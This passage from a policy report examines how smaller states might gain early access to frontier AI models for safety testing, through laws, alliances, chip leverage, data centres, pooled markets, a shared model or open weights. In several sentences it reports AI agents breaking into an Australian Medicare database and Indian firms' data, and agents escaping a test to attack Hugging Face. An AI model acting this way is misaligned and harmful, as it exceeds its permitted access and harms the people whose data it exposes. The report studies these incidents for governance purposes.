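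Canada is also a much closer American ally, which weakens the comparison. A comparison with the European Union avoids some of that problem but gives a less clear answer. The EU's access law did not cover a model that Anthropic kept off the European market, and the EU may have waited as long as India for Mythos. The cases fit the idea that market size gives a government much leverage only when it has a law and the product is on sale there, though two cases and one model can't prove it.

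Market size may still help a government get an agreement. Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June and signed with the science ministry the next day. Chris Ciauri, who runs its international business, called South Korea one of its most important markets in the region. Anthropic announced the Singapore agreement at the opening of its office there. A company that is hiring salespeople in a country has good reason to please the government, and an agreement on safety research is a fairly easy way to do it. Early access to an unreleased model is a bigger concession, and Anthropic did not need to offer it to open either office.

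### A law with small penalties

South Korea looks like a test of the opposite case, a smaller market with a law. Its AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government set that threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a representative in the country.

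But the Act does not require a developer to let officials test a model, before or after release. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them, and a company that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined roughly 30,000 times as much.

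In the invented figures used earlier, the small state that asked third fell $18.3 million short of its target. A Korean fine that the developer was certain to pay would add $20,000. KISA got Mythos in the same week as the Japanese government, whose 2025 AI law has no penalties, and the Australian government, which had no specific AI law. The Korean case is weak evidence of what a state with a smaller market could achieve with a serious penalty, because no law with such a penalty was in force.

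A threat of future law may have worked better in Canada. Solomon had no testing law either when he demanded changes from OpenAI, but the government was preparing a bill on online harms, and public anger over the shooting made the threat of severe measures credible. The institute had the protocols within about a month of his meeting, which is quick for these negotiations. But OpenAI gave up only documents about how it handles dangerous users. It also probably had strong reasons to look cooperative after eight deaths, and a minister can't count on the same pressure every time a developer finishes a model.

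### Alliance, skill and investment

Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Their governments got Mythos Preview within a day of Japan and South Korea, which are American allies but not members. Membership therefore brought no visible head start. Britain had the model in April, but it also had AISI, which had been testing Anthropic's models for two years.

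Friendly relations may still have decided who was on the June list. The countries named in press reports were mostly American allies or partners, with no hostile or neutral state among them for comparison. Intelligence agencies may also have privately shared the results of the American and British tests. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis. The June directive supports this, since it barred Canadians and Australians along with everyone else.

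Neither earlier testing work nor a stake in a developer brought Singapore's government early access. Singaporean institutions had worked on testing Anthropic's models since 2023, including for harmful answers in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic completed in February 2026. GIC invests for financial returns and may never have raised early access with Anthropic, so its stake shows only that owning part of a developer doesn't bring access automatically.

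Testing skill probably matters more than Singapore's experience suggests. AISI had a much larger staff and could test for cyberattacks and dangerous biology, where developers most wanted help. Singapore's specialty, tests in Asian languages, is useful, but a company can usually run them after launch and fix any problems then.

### Warnings that came late

Representatives of national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, probably at the gathering their international network held alongside a machine learning conference. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that the American restrictions on Mythos had unsettled the delegates, who asked for earlier access to relevant information from the US government before it took similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, told Yoo that tighter American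 and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

The delegates wanted only notice that a model was about to become unavailable, so they could warn a hospital or ministry that relied on it. Even that could be hard to arrange. The US institute belongs to the network, but a different part of the Commerce Department issued the June directive, and it gave Anthropic itself only 90 minutes' warning. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that by the end of August, South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, was telling reporters that controls on the best models could return at any time.

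Some governments also learned late that AI agents had broken into systems in their countries. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian healthcare database and opened non-public Medicare files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach in September. CERT-In has said that AI agents gained unauthorised access to sensitive data held by Indian firms, and The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

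Australia's agreement was with Anthropic, so it did not directly help with an incident involving OpenAI. A market-access law might not have helped either, because the model might not yet have been on sale in Australia if the agent was running in a test when it escaped, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A model can therefore harm a country before that country's regulators have any right to examine it.

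Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said in October that many countries were asking the companies, "when some things happen, can we have full transparency immediately?" (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). Sellitto said that Anthropic would share information about incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to the company. Small states have a better chance of getting incident reports than pre-release tests, because reporting takes a developer much less work and can't delay a launch, but they would not learn from the reports what the next model can do.

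### Why a developer might turn them down

The simplest reason is that none of the six can fine a developer a meaningful sum for withholding an unreleased model. The Canadian episode suggests that a developer gives more when it fears a penalty. But Britain can't punish a refusal either, and it has tested several models before launch. The lack of a penalty therefore explains why these governments can't insist on a test, but not why a developer would turn down a useful one.

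Leak risk and staff time are harder to assess from outside. Anthropic let around 200 organisations use a model it considered too dangerous for the public, so it evidently thought it could manage that many accounts. However, those organisations used the model on Anthropic's terms. Pre-release testers may need to be told about unreleased models and given versions with fewer safeguards than usual, which Anthropic did not have to do for these organisations.

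Concern about leaks may also depend on who the users are. According to 박 and 차, the Washington Post reported in June that the organisations with early access included a South Korean telecoms company suspected of links to China. Koreans worried that this would put their country's place in Glasswing at risk. No published evidence shows that the report led to the directive, but the report gives American officials a reason to care about individual foreign users, even in allied countries.

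The evidence better fits the explanation that early testing by these countries would duplicate work already done. Anthropic gave them access for work that nobody else could do for them, such as scanning the Japanese banking system, which AISI isn't going to do. It gave none of them early access to measure the model's capabilities, which American and British teams had already measured. The agreements follow the same pattern, as one includes Korean-language tests and another follows a history of multilingual tests.

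Under the invented figures, a small state has little chance of getting to test. A second team testing alongside the first places a burden of 5 on the developer, and suppose a third team adds the same. A general test by a small state is worth 1.5 and the state's threat adds 0.2, which leaves it 3.3 short. A test of something only that state can examine might be worth 6, and the developer would accept it with 1.2 to spare. But if the developer fears that twenty other governments will then ask for the same treatment, the precedent adds 3 to the burden, and the developer would refuse the specialised test too.

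The fourth reason is that Washington may object. ORF Middle East says that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the White House blocked Anthropic's first plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 120. Officials cited national security and a shortage of computing power. Bessent later told Japan when it would get the model, and India negotiated with American officials as well as with the company. Those governments evidently thought the developer's agreement was not enough.

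The timing of the June expansion also suggests that the decision was made in the United States. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia differ in their laws, intelligence ties and market size, yet all four got access within about a day. If each had negotiated access separately, the dates would probably have been further apart. Anthropic could have chosen the date for commercial reasons, since it had confidentially filed to go public the day before. But American consent would explain why a plan the White House had blocked in the spring could go ahead in June in a larger form.

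However, American objections can't explain the years before 2026. AISI tested American models in 2024 and 2025, and there is no public sign that Washington tried to stop other countries from testing them. Duplication and the lack of any penalty are more likely explanations for that period. Since 2026, a small state has also had to worry about American objections. In the invented figures, even a one-in-1,000 chance of an American penalty of 2,000 gives the developer an expected loss of 2, which is more than the specialist's margin of 1.2.

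### Relying on other institutes' results

These countries may not need their own tests. A model that can break into a company network in Britain can do the same in Canada, and AISI's findings on Mythos Preview are public. This spring, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Any government could use that estimate to judge how soon attackers could download a model close to the best American ones.

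There is also a network for sharing such work, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). India is not on the list. Canada also has a direct partnership with Britain on AI security, which it renewed in October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

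Weaker models can also meet part of the need. Krishnan estimated that India could do 60 to 70% of its cybersecurity testing with models it already had. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) instead gives that figure as the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offer. Nobody seems to have measured either. If the estimate is roughly right, the remaining 30 to 40% probably includes finding the most deeply hidden flaws, the task for which a defender would most want Mythos.

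The network does less than one would expect from its membership. Yoo (2025) reports in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that the members agreed in July 2025 to keep working together despite their governments' diverging approaches, but that some opposed changing the network's name after Britain and the United States had renamed their own institutes. The members changed the name that December from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which coordinates the network, said the change reflected a focus on the science of measurement.

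Members of the network can learn from each other how to design a good test, but that doesn't give them access to unreleased models. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, they used a version of Meta's Llama whose weights anyone could already download. Chatham House notes that the network was not designed for political action, and would like members to share information about threats and support rapid response teams across borders. They could do both without testing models before release.

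Published results are also incomplete, since AISI often withholds its findings and CAISI stopped issuing public reports in June. The most useful results, such as a working method for getting around a new model's safeguards, are among the most dangerous to share. A small state may never know whether the account it received leaves out sensitive findings.

These states could get more from the arrangement by sending AISI questions instead of testers. AISI could add prompts in Korean or Tamil to its existing tests, or check a model against a type of software that Indian banks use. The developer would not have to admit another team, so the extra work and risk of leaks would be small. AISI would need time for the extra tests and access to the models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, anyone relying on British results would have lost their early view of the model too.

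## Other routes to access: chips, data centres, pooled markets and open weights

States that lack both a frontier developer and a large regulated market still have things that American AI companies need. Dutch machines print the circuits on the companies' chips, Korean factories supply memory, and Australia, Canada and Norway have power and land for data centres. Writers on "middle powers", roughly the influential countries other than the United States and China, have proposed several ways to trade such assets for access to AI. Most want these countries to have reliable use of the best models for industry and defence, but a deal that secures this may not let a government test models before release.

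### Withholding machines and memory

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on silicon. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, every leading-edge processor made for companies such as Nvidia depends on ASML equipment at some stage. South Korea is a leading producer of the fast memory that AI chips need, though the American company Micron makes it too.

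If the Dutch government refused export licences for new EUV machines until its testers could examine American models before release, existing chip factories would keep running but would find it hard to expand. AI developers would eventually have less computing power than they had planned. Unlike a sales ban, this threat would also cover models that a developer keeps off the market. A chip shortage would harm a developer far more than a test would, so developers might agree to testing even if they saw only a small chance that the Dutch would carry out the threat.

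Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* is optimistic about Dutch power and argues that the United States does not control the most important source of leverage in the contest over chips. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that middle powers should stop sending AI chips to the United States if Washington denies them its frontier AI and China offers them access.

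An earlier dispute gives some idea of what ASML is worth in a negotiation. From 2022 to 2024 Washington pressed the Dutch to stop selling China some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, draws on interviews with senior former officials from both governments. (Dylan used to lead policy work at AISI.)

The Dutch agreed to controls in January 2023, imposed them only in June, and let ASML keep shipping under licence into January 2024. China's share of the company's sales doubled from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The Dutch seemed to be getting their way, but according to Dylan, the two governments had fixed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington noticed how much ASML was shipping. The United States could also have applied its own export rules to the machines from the start, because they contain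 American technology. Former American officials said they held back mainly out of regard for alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

US retaliation would have hurt the Dutch. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for EUV machines, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Washington could also have extended the dispute to finance or security. Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it controls something the other side cannot easily replace, would lose less than the other side by withholding it, and can withstand retaliation for long enough. The first is the only condition the Dutch clearly met.

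The case doesn't prove that ASML is useless as leverage, because former officials have some reason to play down how much an ally worried them, and the dispute concerned a costly American demand rather than a modest Dutch request. But a government needs to test every new model, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers turn to other suppliers. A government could use the threat to win a multi-year testing agreement, but it would then have little left to threaten if the developer broke it.

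States could more plausibly gain access through a trade than through a threat. Chatham House suggests that they offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Such a deal would let states use the models, but they would have to negotiate early testing as an extra term.

### Hosting data centres

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some American companies build data centres abroad, where the host government can send in inspectors, demand records or cut the power.

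*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a state could develop such powers into oversight of AI. Companies would notify the government before large training runs. Auditors would later receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and regulators might eventually delay a release until independent tests showed acceptable risk. A host with such rules could learn of a new model months before launch, in time to test it.

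Hosting data centres helps a government test an unreleased model only if the model is in the country. Data centres that handle customers' requests mostly hold models that the developer has already released. A developer that dislikes the host's rules can train and test new models at home and send only finished ones abroad. Even if unreleased weights are on the servers, officials who seize the machines may get only encrypted files.

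Belfield's main incentive for companies to comply is access to advanced chips. Washington, unlike Norway, can use that incentive because it controls exports of Nvidia's chips. US authority also extends to chips used abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing power to Chinese customers, and that centres in Asia now have spare capacity. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Brookings says will remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

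A host country may do better to negotiate before anyone builds the data centre. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommended "compute-for-access deals" in an interview with the podcaster Reed. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns importers that developers might raise prices, ration computing power when it is scarce, or cut a country off. Contracts with several suppliers in different places help with the first two risks, but he thinks no country can fully protect itself against a cutoff.

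All of this concerns use after release. A government could also make early testing a condition of the building permit, but if several countries were competing for the data centre, the developer might choose one without that condition. Once the centre is running, the developer can't easily move it, so a threat to cut its power becomes more serious, but carrying out that threat would scare off later investors.

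### Pooling markets and purchasing

Several states could agree that nobody may sell a frontier model in any of their countries until a joint team has tested it. Developers' revenue by country would indicate how much pressure this would create, but good public figures are scarce. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market. The British and Japanese economies are each about a fifth the size of the EU's, and those of Canada, South Korea and Australia are each about a tenth. If AI spending is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, these five countries would add 10 or 11 percentage points, bringing their combined share with the EU to about a quarter. India would add about three more points.

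In the invented figures used earlier, a group of this size without India could threaten a loss of about 1,000, half of what the host state could impose. A developer could still launch in the United States first and make the group wait, but the more revenue is at stake, the more attractive it becomes to avoid that delay by handing over the model a few weeks before launch. One joint test would also cost the developer much less than six separate ones. By pooling their markets, governments could therefore get to test ordinary commercial models before release, which the EU's AI Act does not require. Pooling would not have helped with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not put that model on general sale.

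Governments could begin with their own purchasing, which would not require a law covering private sales. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that shared technical standards can pool the purchasing power of middle powers. Brookings wants binding, reciprocal public procurement to give the group's industrial AI companies reliable customers. Neither proposal covers testing, but governments could likewise buy only from developers that let a joint team test new models early. Developers would risk losing only public contracts, so they would face less pressure than under a law covering private sales.

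Keeping the group together may be harder than writing the rule. A developer could offer its new model on launch day to the first country that drops the condition. The United States could offer even more, and according to Stanford FSI it would have an incentive to make separate deals with members if it saw a joint effort as a challenge to its security.

Britain might be the first to leave, because it already has early access and could lose it by joining. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) imagines the US government luring Britain away from a different coalition, formed to build a shared model, by offering data centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. He also doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join that coalition, because they need American security guarantees. Without Britain, Japan and South Korea, the market share in the estimate above falls from about 25%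 to 18%.

The United States may also have begun to discourage such groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter concerns Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose declaration Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed. The draft says that signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a testing alliance that has nothing to do with China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

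The EU can hold 27 countries to one rule because the Commission and a common court enforce it. A wider group would need a treaty with similar enforcement, or members could drop the condition whenever a popular model was about to launch.

### Siding with one power

A state can also commit itself to the American or the Chinese side and ask for guaranteed access in return. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital, energy and position in the region to become the first international partner in Stargate, an American data centre project, and to gain access to advanced models. Smaller or poorer states may have less to offer. Stanford FSI thinks exchanging assured access for safety commitments would work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

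Aligning with a larger power is quick and relatively cheap, and that power can offer things a developer can't. Washington could promise not to block an ally's tests, or let the ally's experts work alongside CAISI's. If such a promise covered unreleased models, the ally would be able to test them before release. Chatham House describes the Emirati deal as providing infrastructure and access to models, and doesn't mention early testing.

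The main objection is that the ally can't enforce the guarantee. The June 2026 directive apparently made no exception for friendly countries. Leicht attributes it to domestic cybersecurity worries and thinks the administration did not seriously consider the effects on allies. If he is right, good relations would not have helped. Leicht also writes in *Import Imperatives* that the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal, perhaps the closest existing example of what he recommends, has stalled.

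A guarantee might also remain in force but become less useful. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a later post on Dylan's blog, compares AI with the F-35 fighter, whose buyers get different levels of access depending on their political alignment and investment. Washington could let an ally's companies keep the ordinary version of a model but deny the ally's testers the version with reduced safeguards. An ally that wanted early tests would therefore need an agreement that specified the version, the date and the conditions for suspending access.

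Siding with China would do little to help a state test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and the state might lose the access to American models it already had. It might gain early access to Chinese models, but these are mostly weaker than the best American ones, and their developers publish the weights of many of them anyway.

### Building a shared frontier model

A group of states could build its own frontier developer and become a host. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot but believes they are of the right order of magnitude.

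| Item | Leicht's estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Computing power to use until those data centres open | 25 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up elsewhere | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Payments and subsidies to limit opposition at home | 80 |
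| Total | 486–511 |

He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after it starts. The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. In June he told Reed that a larger group including Britain, Japan and South Korea could afford it, but that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. Actual public spending is much smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money.

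Though meant to make its members less dependent on the United States, the project would also need Nvidia's chips and, at the start, American coding agents to write much of its software. Washington could withhold both. Leicht's answer is for the members to threaten to restrict supplies of lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States stopped chip sales to the project. Dylan's account of the Dutch negotiations counts against this plan. In its favour, the threat would come from a whole coalition, Washington would only have to keep allowing sales, and Nvidia would have a reason to lobby on the coalition's side.

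In 2024, Belfield proposed a partnership led by the United States, in which American companies and allied governments would train frontier models together. This would avoid the fight over chips and give allies a place in a leading project. But Washington has since become more protective of its lead, and the partnership would require it to give other governments a share in decisions it now makes alone.

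The members of either project could test their own model at every stage, with access to its weights and the staff who built it. They would gain no right to test other developers' models, but they could learn roughly what a rival American model might do by studying their own equally capable one. They could also offer the US government early access to their model in exchange for early access to American ones.

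Leicht himself expects governments to decline, since they would be borrowing for a speculative technology with no clear way to earn the money back. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but worries that readers will take it as a case for doing nothing. *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes a less ambitious plan, in which state-backed laboratories would build models below the frontier for governments to fall back on if they lost access to American ones. Leicht objects that such models would be inadequate if Washington restricted access to frontier models and unnecessary if it didn't.

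Neither side of this argument mentions that a fallback model can also help a government get access to foreign models for testing. If its hospitals can switch to a domestic model, it can more credibly threaten to ban a foreign one that its testers have not seen.

### Open weights

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The weights give testers deeper access than most governments could negotiate for a closed model. The US government has used this access to examine Chinese models. CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April.

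Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

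AISI measured only cyber skills, and it treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also did not tune its methods to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not a cyber leader at the time, so on that test it was more than seven months behind the leading closed models.

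The comparison's most important limit is that it only includes closed models from February 2026 or earlier. It leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and AISI says its result does not predict how soon open models will match them.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several kinds of capability | About 8 months |
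| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier closed models' scores | 93 days |

The third row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last from Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. The estimates differ partly because they use different models and tests. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. American rules are limiting Chinese developers' access to chips, and companies such as Anthropic have strengthened their defences against distillation.

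AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download something similar. A state that can test only open weights doesn't get that time from its own tests, because attackers can download the model on the same day. It can still find out which dangers have arrived, warn its hospitals and banks, and train its testers. Checking Chinese models is also useful in itself. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report from @IT, cites an estimate that Chinese models accounted for 63% of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in the first week of July 2026, up from 4.5% in early 2025.

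Governments cannot count on developers to keep publishing weights. Meta kept Muse Spark closed partly because it triggered the company's internal safety thresholds, and Alibaba has kept some of its recent models closed, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. @IT reports that developers are generally waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

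That wait can help testers. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI. On The Last Ones, a test with a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The assessment came after release but before the weights were due, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. The testers had no reported power to make Moonshot AI delay publishing them.
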